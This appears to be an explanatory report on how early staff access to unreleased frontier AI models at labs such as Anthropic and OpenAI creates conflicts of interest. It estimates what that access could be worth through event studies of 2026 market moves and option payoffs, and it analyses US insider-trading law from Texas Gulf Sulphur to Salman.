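# Conflicts of interest when AI lab staff have early access to frontier models

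## What AI lab staff know and can use before the public

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Staff at these companies test each new model before customers can buy it, and many work with it for weeks or months. During that time they know things about the model that investors, competitors and customers do not, and they can use it when few outsiders can.

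Much of this early access is unavoidable, since nobody can test a model without running it, but staff can also use it for private gain. An engineer who learns that an upcoming model will do most of what a software company's products do could bet against that company's shares. A colleague could use the same model to run a side business before rivals have access to it. Securities law, employment contracts and the labs' own rules each cover some of this conduct. Banks have long policed similar temptations among their staff, who routinely handle other companies' secrets.

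### From training to release

A lab first trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Researchers measure unfinished versions, so a small group usually has a fair idea of the model's abilities before this training ends. The lab then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and tests it for usefulness and risk.

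Internal deployment comes next, or more often alongside. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, defined it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The stages overlap in practice: Anthropic's staff were already using its Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of its development, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

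Stix and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for an internal user group's ability and permission to reach an AI system before its external deployment. For conflicts of interest, the term also has to cover permission to see a model's results, because a person can profit from a test score without ever using the model. The group with access may be the whole company (including contractors, if their contracts allow it), selected teams, or only a few people such as the chief executive and the board. Stix and colleagues could not establish which arrangement any given lab uses, because labs publish so little about it.

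Some outsiders also get early access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had received nonpublic information about how those companies used them. A METR employee on that project may therefore have known more about how the four labs compared than almost anyone employed by one of them. Companies called launch partners receive a model early to prepare for it or build on it. One of them, the publicly traded cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, said it had early access to Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testing institutes nonpublic versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests,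 so that officials could try to break them.

The table shows what each of these groups is likely to have, though practice varies by lab and by model.

| Group | What they are likely to know | Whether they can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Test scores, weaknesses, training progress | Yes, sometimes without safety filters |
| Sales, policy and communications staff | Launch date, price, partners, planned announcements | Only if access extends beyond technical teams |
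| Executives and board members | Most of the above, plus pending deals | Usually, and in the narrowest case nobody else can |
| Contractors | Whatever their task reveals | Depends on the contract |
| Outside testers | Test results, sometimes internal usage | Yes, for testing |
| Launch partners | Abilities in their own field, approximate timing | Yes, for agreed purposes |
| Officials | Risk findings, sometimes launch plans | Sometimes |

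### How far internal models run ahead

The most capable models typically spend weeks or months in internal use before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The firmest dates are for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Stix and colleagues found a longer interval for Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024.

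Delaney and colleagues think the interval has shortened since GPT-4, and cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. The evidence for that is thin. They concede in a footnote that three weeks is how long METR had the model before launch, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for much longer. For more recent models, outsiders often have no dates. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, says only that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have been in internal use before release.

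Some models are never released. Meta, for example, built a tool called TestGen-LLM to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook, and deployed it only within the company. Even when a lab releases a model, its staff may keep a better version. Delaney and colleagues count as internal use any deployment of a released model with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters, and they describe "helpful-only" variants, which lack the filters in public versions. Staff may also be able to run a model with far more computing power per question than a customer would pay for, which can improve its answers considerably. Rules based only on a model's release date will not cover these kinds of access.

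Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much more capable a lab's internal models are than its public ones at any moment. Charnock and colleagues report a suggestive figure, an average fourfold gain in productivity among Anthropic's staff from Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how much of that gain staff could have had from a model already on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers and the public know little about how labs develop and deploy their most advanced systems, especially those in internal use. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose how internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack, as well as roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. Labs have reasons to resist, because such disclosures could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release.

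There is reason to expect the gap to widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant predicted that labs would hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained from them, partly to stop competitors from copying the originals. Others pointed to pressures in the opposite direction, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. The sample is small and these are forecasts, but labs do have an incentive to hold such models back, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab while its competitors lack it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026)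 adds that what a lab does with its best system today shapes what it can sell later, and when. Staff who see that internal work may therefore be able to foresee products beyond the next launch.

The gap between the models available to staff and to the public matters more here than a model's absolute ability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes a similar point about cybersecurity, using a game-theoretic model of a software defender and an attacker. If both get a new AI model at once, neither gains a lead. If the defender gets it first, while the attacker remains one generation behind, the defender has time to repair flaws, and the benefit depends on the distance between the two AI models. Private gain plausibly works in much the same way. An employee gets no edge from a highly capable model that everyone else has too, but may get a useful one from a modest lead.

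### Information about a model and use of the model

Early access gives staff information about the model, including its abilities and weaknesses, its release date, its launch partners, and discoveries that people have made with it. It also lets them use the model as a tool. Stix and colleagues call this use "privileged application" and describe a range from help with everyday queries to delegating whole projects.

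Lab staff can gain an advantage over the public by knowing about an unreleased model or by using it. Suppose a member of the policy team learns that her lab will release a model next Tuesday that drafts commercial contracts better than any product on the market. She has never used the model, but if she bets against a listed company that sells contract-drafting software, she is exploiting what she knows about the release. Now suppose an engineer runs an unreleased model over published company accounts and buys the shares it ranks highest. His advantage comes from using the model, since all the facts in his analysis are public and he may know nothing confidential about the companies.

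Staff who use a model to find software flaws also gain nonpublic information. Mythos Preview can discover "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, without human guidance. An employee who runs it on a popular operating system and finds a serious flaw now holds a secret about another company's product. The model's ability to find such flaws is also a secret about the lab, and it could matter to investors in every cybersecurity company.

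An announcement makes information about a model public, but staff keep the advantage of using the model until outsiders can use something comparable. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it released the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available, on the grounds that its hacking abilities would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. From that day anyone could trade on the news that the model existed, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use it. A rule that stops staff from trading until the announcement would have dealt with part of the problem of inside information, but not with the advantage staff got from using the model.

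### Conflicts of interest and some trading terms

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could sway how they do their job or use what the job gives them. Having one is not misconduct. A safety tester who owns shares in her lab has a conflict when she must decide whether to report a problem that could delay a launch, even if she reports it promptly and in full. She acts on the conflict if she plays down the problem to protect the share price, or sells her shares before telling anyone. Labs pay staff partly in shares, so they cannot avoid employing people with conflicts. They can require staff to declare their interests, bar people with a large stake in the outcome from some decisions, and forbid particular acts.

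The law most closely polices trading on material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information that the public lacks and that a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to trade. A strong model's unannounced launch date may well qualify. A published test score does not, because it is public, and neither does the name of the lab's new caterer, because it would not matter to a reasonable investor. Courts apply more exact tests for both "material" and "nonpublic".

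Staff who expect good news can buy shares. Those who expect bad news for another company can sell its shares short or buy put options. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them to the lender. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share price falls. Options magnify the return on a small stake. For example, a share might trade at $100 while a put option to sell it at $95 costs $2. If the share falls to $80, a short seller makes $20. The option holder can buy the share for $80 and sell it for $95, making $13 after subtracting the $2 paid for the option. If the share stays above $95, the option expires worthless and its holder loses the $2.

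### Which labs have publicly traded shares

What staff own, and how easily they can sell it, depends on whether their employer is listed on a stock exchange. Two of the main labs changed listing status in 2026.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50, rose to almost $115 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. An employee with 10,000 shares would have seen their value fall by about $200,000 from the day's high. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day, Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected the listing to make many of them millionaires. The company also created a class of shares for employees other than its co-founders.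 According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights, so the employees' financial stake lies in their other shares.

xAI reached the stock market by another route. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026), and SpaceX itself listed on Nasdaq on 12 June under the symbol SPCX. Google DeepMind likewise belongs to a listed parent, Alphabet, and Meta is a listed company that develops its models in-house.

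OpenAI is still private, so its staff cannot sell their shares on an exchange and generally have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. The company filed confidentially for a listing earlier in 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year, citing the safety work the company had to do, as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. Garfinkle (2026) gave 2027 as the new window in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

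The trades likely to tempt lab staff depend on their employer. Anthropic's employees hold shares in a company whose main business is its models, so news about a model can directly affect their wealth. The share prices of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also depend on other businesses, such as advertising or rocket launches. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, but its employees can still buy or sell shares in chipmakers, software companies and rival labs whose prospects an unreleased model might change.

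## How much early knowledge of a model can be worth

For a trader, the value of a secret about an unreleased model depends on how far prices move when the secret comes out and how much the trader can bet beforehand. Finance researchers estimate the price move with a method called an event study. They can then use option prices to calculate how much a trader could gain from that move with a small stake.

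### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share did when some news came out with what it would probably have done otherwise. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

*The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper, uses a typical version. For each company, it fits a straight line relating the share's daily returns to the market's, using trading days from 250 to 30 days before the event. The line's intercept, alpha, is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and its slope, beta, is how many percent the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. The predicted return is alpha plus beta times the market's return that day. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

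If a software company's stock has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2, its predicted return is 0.6% on a day when the market rises 0.5%. If the stock falls 4% that day, its abnormal return is −4.6%, so the raw fall understates the effect of the news. The correction can also change the sign. When Cisco's takeover of the software company Splunk became news, shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 0.8%. Their predicted return was about −1.5%, so their abnormal return was +0.7%, according to figures in *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026).

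Researchers can predict the normal return in other ways. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) tried the share's average return over the past year, the market line, and a five-factor model that also accounts for traits such as company size and profitability. The choice of method seldom matters much when a share moves 7% in a day, but it can matter a lot when the move is 1%.

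Other news is a more serious problem. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the window around the event has to be short enough to contain no other material news. This is difficult because AI labs release models so often. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studies US government bond yields around model releases, found that many of its windows overlapped, and used a regression that allows several releases to affect yields on the same day.

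Leaks shift part of the price move to before the official date, so a study of the announcement alone will understate what the secret was worth. Reversals have the opposite effect. If investors panic and then recover, a one-day window includes the whole panic, while a longer window includes the recovery but also more unrelated news. A trader who closes the bet at the bottom keeps the profit even if the price recovers, so the short window may be better for estimating private gain, even when it is worse for estimating what the news meant for the company.

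### Four price moves in 2026

In each of the following cases, some people knew the news before it became public, but that is not evidence that any of them traded on it.

On 5 February Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial work that could run analyses of company data and filings that might take a person days, and financial-services shares fell. Days earlier, the company's new legal tool had set off a broad sell-off in software shares, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Semafor doesn't report the size of either fall or how long staff had known about the tools, though the people who built them and planned their launch must have known before customers did. Investors were still reacting to the legal tool when the financial one arrived, so it would be hard to separate their effects in an event study. One analyst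 thought the panic was "probably misplaced" because security concerns would keep large companies from deploying such tools.

On 27 March, shares in Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Zscaler and Okta fell before the market opened. *Fortune* had just reported on a leaked Anthropic document about Claude Mythos, in which the company said it feared attackers would use such models to outpace defenders. Anthropic's content system made files public by default, and the company blamed the leak on human error, according to Kawa, in *Cyber stocks plunge after reportedly leaked document shows Anthropic is worried*. Staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so some of them were 31 days ahead of the market. Anyone who found the unprotected files before *Fortune* published would have had a shorter lead. Kawa covers only premarket trading and gives no percentages,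 so the article doesn't show how much of the fall lasted. The same shares had already slumped in late February, when Anthropic launched a security feature.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Two days later, shares in Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit fell between 6% and 8%, Salesforce fell 3%, and a fund that tracks the software sector fell about 4%, according to Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026). The wider market rose that day, so the fund's abnormal return was probably worse than −4%. By then, some Anthropic staff had known about the model for 44 days. About 50 outside organisations also had access, though it is unclear how many had it before the announcement.

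The delay makes the cause of the April fall less certain. A study of 7 April alone would miss the fall, and extending it to 9 April would include two more days of other news. Investors had also learned about the model from the leak in March. The software fund was already in a long slump, down about 25% for the year before trading on 9 April and nearly 28% by the end of that day.

### Bitcoin and the encryption warning

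The longest reported head start came before December's fall in bitcoin, a cryptocurrency whose security depends on cryptography. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption to be upgraded faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. By the next day bitcoin had fallen 14%, from above $59,000 to about $51,000, before climbing back above $54,000, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

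Bitcoin fell a second time on the evening of 4 December, losing about 10% in half an hour. The next day it touched $43,303, 29% below its 1 December peak of $61,243, according to price data in Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports a lower price.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm until 5 December, after these falls, that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and gave up the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic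 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that labs and officials had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, so some people may have been months ahead of the market. The NSA later tried to keep the group small. Some weeks before the warning, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a dedicated team, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither company has confirmed this. Knowledge had also spread beyond the labs and the government by 3 December, when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "we were briefed on something" (MarketWatch, *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech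 warns*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much of bitcoin's fall came from the secret. Rumours about AI and encryption had been circulating the week before. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The NSA's warning, a joint statement from eight technology companies and a calmer government statement all came out on 2 December, according to the timeline in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

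Borrowed money then made the fall larger. Many cryptocurrency investors trade with loans, and when prices drop they have to sell to cover them. More than 500,000 traders had faced such forced sales by early on 5 December, Berkowitz reported. Bitcoin had also been falling for a month. Inquisitr's figures imply a price of roughly $82,000 on 4 November, so about a quarter of its value had gone before the warning. The 14% drop is therefore a better estimate of the warning's effect than the 29%, since it covers about a day and came before the worst of the forced selling. Even that figure lacks a proper benchmark, because researchers normally use bitcoin itself to stand for the cryptocurrency market. (Bitcoin is not a share, and the law treats trades in it differently.)

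### The average release moves prices less

These episodes made news because prices moved a lot, so they are weak evidence of what a typical secret is worth. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) offer a broader check in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used usage records from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models, to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then ranked listed companies by how closely each share price moved with that measure.

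Around model releases by the leading labs, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Someone who bought $10,000 of the most exposed shares and sold short $10,000 of the least exposed would have made about $170 on the average release, before costs. After adjustment for other known influences on share returns, the gap was 0.9%, and the evidence for it was weaker (significant only at the 10% level). Other labs' releases had smaller effects.

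Much of that gain was available without secret information. The most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.60% in an average week, and by 0.34% even when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases. Knowing only a release date therefore seems to be worth little, but knowing which release will surprise people may be worth far more. Borri and colleagues cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 5% after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT.

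### What $10,000 could become

A 7% fall, in the middle of the range for Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit on 9 April, shows what a well-placed bet could earn. A share with an annual volatility of 40% typically moves about 2.5% in a day. If it trades at $100, a 30-day put option to sell it at that price costs about $4.57. This figure assumes zero interest rates and comes from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value an option from the share price, the time left and the expected volatility.

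If the share drops 7% overnight, to $93, the put is worth about $8.76. The holder could exercise it immediately to make $7, and the rest of its value reflects the chance of a further fall. A trader who had spent $10,000 on these puts could sell them for about $19,200. Shorting $10,000 of the same shares would make $700, less the cost of borrowing them.

The put loses much more than the short sale if the trader is wrong. Its value shrinks every day that nothing happens, as the table shows.

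| What the share does | $10,000 spent on puts | $10,000 of shares sold short |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 7% overnight | Gains about $9,200 | Gains $700 |
| Is still at $100 after a week | Loses about $1,200 | Breaks even |
| Is at $100 when the puts expire | Loses $10,000 | Breaks even |
| Rises 7% overnight | Loses about $5,600 | Loses $700 |

The puts can also lose value faster than the table shows if the share price barely moves on the news. Options cost more when traders expect large moves, and less once the uncertainty passes. If expected volatility dropped from 40% to 30% after an announcement that left the share at $100, the puts would immediately lose about $2,500.

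Even so, the trader can make money on average while being wrong more often than right. If the share were certain to move 7% overnight in one direction or the other, buying puts would be profitable on average as long as the chance of a fall was above about 38%. A short seller would need that chance to be above 50%. A small information advantage can therefore be valuable, even to someone with only a few thousand dollars to stake.

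The amount invested also matters more than the percentage return. An engineer who invested $10,000 would make at most $9,200 in this example, while a fund could make millions from the same secret. Courts would use a separate legal test to decide whether the secret was material.

### Direction is harder to predict than importance

Lab staff can often tell that a model matters by measuring what it can do. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Anyone who saw such results before the public did could reasonably have concluded that the model would matter to security companies.

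The direction in which security companies' share prices would move is much less obvious. A model that can break into computers could make existing security products look useless, or frighten customers into buying more of them. Investors took the first view in March, when security shares fell on the Mythos leak, and the second in December. MarketWatch reported that on the morning after the NSA's warning, Cloudflare was up 11% before the market opened, Palo Alto Networks 10% and CrowdStrike 8.5%. An employee who concluded from March that alarming news about AI hurts security companies, and bet against them in December, would have lost money.

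Shares of similar companies can also move in opposite directions on the same news. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* used language models to look for companies whose shares might respond to another company's secret. After the Splunk news, Datadog, which ranked as most similar, had an abnormal return of −2.4%, while Elastic gained 3.3% and Snowflake lost 4.5%. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) also describes share prices responding unevenly across companies to announcements of what AI agents can do, though he calls his event studies exploratory.

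An asset's price can rise after bad news. *Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) examines ZEC, the token of the cryptocurrency network Zcash, after a flaw was discovered in the network. In the 24 hours after notice of the flaw, the token rose 18.5% more than its usual relation to bitcoin would predict. It fell only after it emerged that nobody could rule out past exploitation, by about 16% on the same measure. A trader who had known about the flaw and bet on an immediate fall would therefore have lost money. The paper does not claim that the disclosures caused these price moves.

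Timing adds to the difficulty, because outsiders may decide when the news comes out. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the AI companies expected. A researcher who knew of the weaknesses in the summer could not have predicted the month they would become public, and a 30-day put bought too early would have expired before then.

A trader who is sure when a share price will move, but not in which direction, can buy a call option as well as a put. A call gives the right to buy the share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share rises. With the same $100 share, $10,000 split equally between the two options would become about $11,500 after a 7% fall overnight, or about $12,100 after a 7% rise. In this example, a trader who knows only that the news is important earns roughly $1,500 to $2,100, compared with $9,200 for one who also knows that the price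 will fall. A rule that stopped staff only from betting against companies would still allow this trade.

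## Testing a trade against US insider trading law

No US federal statute expressly bans insider trading, as Axelrod and Engelmyer point out in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. Judges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, derived the ban from a general prohibition on fraud. An unfair trade can therefore be lawful, because a trader commits fraud only if he deceives someone to whom he owes honesty.

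The general prohibition, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, outlaws using any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks SEC rules in connection with buying or selling a security. The SEC adopted Rule 10b-5 under that section in 1942. The rule's current text appears in *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. It forbids schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and any conduct that works as a fraud on another person, but it does not mention inside information.

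Whether a lab employee's trade violates Rule 10b-5 depends on six questions. Does the trade involve a security? Is the information nonpublic? Is it material? Did someone breach a duty? Did the trader act on the basis of the information? Did the trader intend to deceive? A clear "no" to any of these normally defeats a claim under the rule, although the same conduct may break other laws.

### Is there a security?

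Shares are securities, and so are put and call options on shares. Section 10(b) applies whether or not the company is listed, because it covers securities registered on a national exchange and "any security not so registered", as the Supreme Court quoted it in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). An OpenAI employee who sells shares to an outside investor in a company-arranged sale is therefore subject to the same rule as an Anthropic employee who sells on the Nasdaq. If she knows that the next model has failed badly in training and the investor does not, she should not sell.

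The rule also protects staff who sell shares to their employer. Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled skincare company with no listed shares, bought back stock from its employees before GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2009 to buy it at a far higher price. The SEC sued Stiefel and its former chief executive over the buybacks in 2011. A private lab that bought shares from its staff while hiding a breakthrough from them would risk a similar lawsuit.

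Bitcoin and the contracts sold on prediction markets are harder to classify, and other statutes cover much of the trading in them.

### Is the information nonpublic?

In November 1963 geologists at Texas Gulf Sulphur, an American mining company, drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and struck unusually rich copper and zinc. The company kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land. Over the next five months several of its directors, officers and employees bought shares and call options. The shares traded at about $18 when the company finished drilling the first hole and about $58 a month after it announced the find in April 1964. In 1968 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that insiders who traded on the secret had broken Rule 10b-5.

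One director waited until the press conference was over, then called his broker within minutes, more than half an hour before the story ran on the Dow Jones news wire. The judges held that he had still acted too early. Information becomes public once investors at large have had a fair chance to receive it, which may be some time after the first outsider hears it.

News now travels faster, but the principle still matters for leaks. Although anyone who found the leaked Mythos document could open it, hardly any investors had seen it before *Fortune* reported on it, so a court would probably have treated its contents as nonpublic until then.

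Rumours can also make it unclear whether information is public. O'Hagan, a lawyer who traded before a takeover bid, pointed out that newspapers had already reported the bidder's interest in the target. The Supreme Court left that argument for the lower court to consider. An employee who can confirm a rumour usually still knows something investors do not, because the share price reflects their doubts about the rumour.

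### Is it material?

The Supreme Court set the basic test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders must be told before a vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In other words, a reasonable investor would likely see the fact as having significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

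In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied that test to Rule 10b-5. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. It argued that such talks are immaterial until the companies agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that argument and adopted the approach from the Texas Gulf Sulphur case. When an event is uncertain, courts must weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

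Suppose a lab's staff know there is a 60% chance that a new model will be released next month, and a release would raise the lab's share price by 10%:

0.60 × 10% = 6%

Suppose a release would raise a company's share price by 10%, and investors put the chance of a release at 20%. The price already includes about 2% of that rise. If an employee has confidential information that the chance is 60%, the information is worth about another 4%, and most investors would want to know it before trading. If the release would raise the price by only 1%, the information is worth about 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

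This calculation shows that a low probability doesn't make a secret safe to trade on. A 5% chance of an event that would double the share price counts as much as a 50% chance of one that would raise it by 10%. The calculation also shows why the same model could be material to Anthropic but immaterial to Alphabet, which is more diversified. Courts don't calculate a figure and compare it with a threshold, though, and the Supreme Court has never named a percentage.

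Whether a reasonable investor would consider a routine launch important may be a close question, because the average release moves share prices little, but the insider's own behaviour can decide the question. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, the judges treated the insiders' purchases, including short-dated call options, as evidence that the drilling results were important. An engineer who puts his savings into 30-day options before a launch will struggle to argue that no reasonable investor would have cared about it.

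### Did anyone breach a duty?

Vincent Chiarella worked in the composing room of a New York financial printer. The takeover documents he handled had blanks or false names in place of the companies' names, but he worked out the targets from other details and bought their shares. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months, and a jury convicted him on 17 counts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) because he had no relationship with the people who sold him their shares, and merely possessing nonpublic information did not oblige him to disclose it to them. European law is broader and does not generally require a breach of duty.

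Under the classical theory of insider trading, an employee has a relationship of trust with his own company's shareholders, so he must tell them what he knows or refrain from trading its shares. As Manabat recounts in *Artificial Insider*, the SEC laid down this "disclose or abstain" rule in 1961, and the Second Circuit adopted it in the Texas Gulf Sulphur case. In practice, lab staff must abstain because they have no authority to publish the lab's secrets.

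The theory also covers some people who are not employees. In *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that lawyers, accountants and consultants can owe the same duty to shareholders when a company gives them information solely for its own purposes and expects them to keep it confidential. A contractor who tests an unreleased model for a listed lab is probably an insider of that lab when trading its shares.

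### Stealing the employer's secret

The classical theory doesn't cover an employee who uses his employer's secrets to trade another company's shares. R. Foster Winans wrote for "Heard on the Street", a *Wall Street Journal* column that could move share prices. He told stockbrokers what the next columns would contain, and they traded before publication. The scheme made $690,000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*. Prosecutors told the court that about $31,000 of that went to Winans and his roommate, David Carpenter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds Fraud Guilt of Newsman*.

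Winans had deceived the *Journal*, though he owed no duty to the shareholders of the companies he wrote about. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court noted that he knew the newspaper's rule that a column's contents were confidential until publication. The justices split evenly on whether his conduct was securities fraud, so those convictions stood but set no precedent. They unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions, reasoning that a company's confidential information is its property.

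The Court settled the securities question ten years later. James O'Hagan was a partner at Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm advising Grand Metropolitan on a possible bid for Pillsbury, the food company. He did no work on the deal. He began buying Pillsbury call options in August 1988 and eventually held 2,500. He also bought about 5,000 shares at just under $39 each. When Grand Metropolitan announced its bid in October, the share price rose to nearly $60, and O'Hagan made more than $4.3 million.

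O'Hagan was not an insider of Pillsbury, so the classical theory could not apply. The Supreme Court held that he could still be liable under section 10(b), because he had secretly used information that belonged to his firm and its client while pretending to be loyal to them. Under this misappropriation theory, the victim of the deception is the source of the information, even though the person on the other side of the trade may also lose out. This is the theory most likely to apply to lab employees who use the lab's secrets to bet on other companies. *SEC v. Panuwat* tested how far it extends to the shares of similar companies.

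Such a duty can also arise outside a job. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, a person owes one if they agree to keep information confidential, if they and the source have a habit of sharing confidences, or if they get the information from a spouse, parent, child or sibling. In June 2026 the government charged Justin Jennings, a former professional footballer, with making more than $2.7 million by trading on secrets from his girlfriend's work laptop. She worked for an investor relations firm and had given him the password, according to *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny. The government says their close relationship created the duty, and does not claim that she tipped him or knew about his trades. O'Melveny thinks the case could test whether the SEC had the power to make the rule. Lab staff who work from home should still assume that a partner who reads their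 screen and trades could face charges.

A stricter rule applies to takeovers by tender offer, a public offer to buy a listed company's shares directly from its shareholders. If a lab is preparing a tender offer, Rule 14e-3 can bar trading by anyone who has information about the offer and knows that it came from the bidder, the target or their advisers. The government does not have to prove that the trader breached a duty.

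### When a tip breaks the law

In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding of America, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that its assets were vastly overstated. Dirks interviewed other employees, urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, and discussed his findings with clients. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding's securities before the fraud became public. The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information.

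The Supreme Court overturned that decision. Someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip and the recipient knows or should know about the breach. Courts decide whether there was a breach by asking whether the insider would personally benefit from the disclosure. The benefit may be money, a reputation that brings in future earnings, or the satisfaction of making a gift to "a trading relative or friend". The Equity Funding employees had wanted to expose a fraud, so neither they nor Dirks had broken the rule.

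In *Salman v. United States* (2016), Maher Kara, an investment banker, passed inside information to his brother Michael, who passed it to Bassam Salman, a friend and relative by marriage. Salman made more than $1.5 million trading on it, according to The D&O Diary (2016). He argued that Maher had received nothing valuable in return. Maher testified that he once offered Michael money and Michael asked for information instead. The Court found this testimony telling, according to the law firm Goodwin (2016). It upheld Salman's conviction, reasoning that giving a relative a tip to trade on is much like making the trade oneself and giving him the profits.

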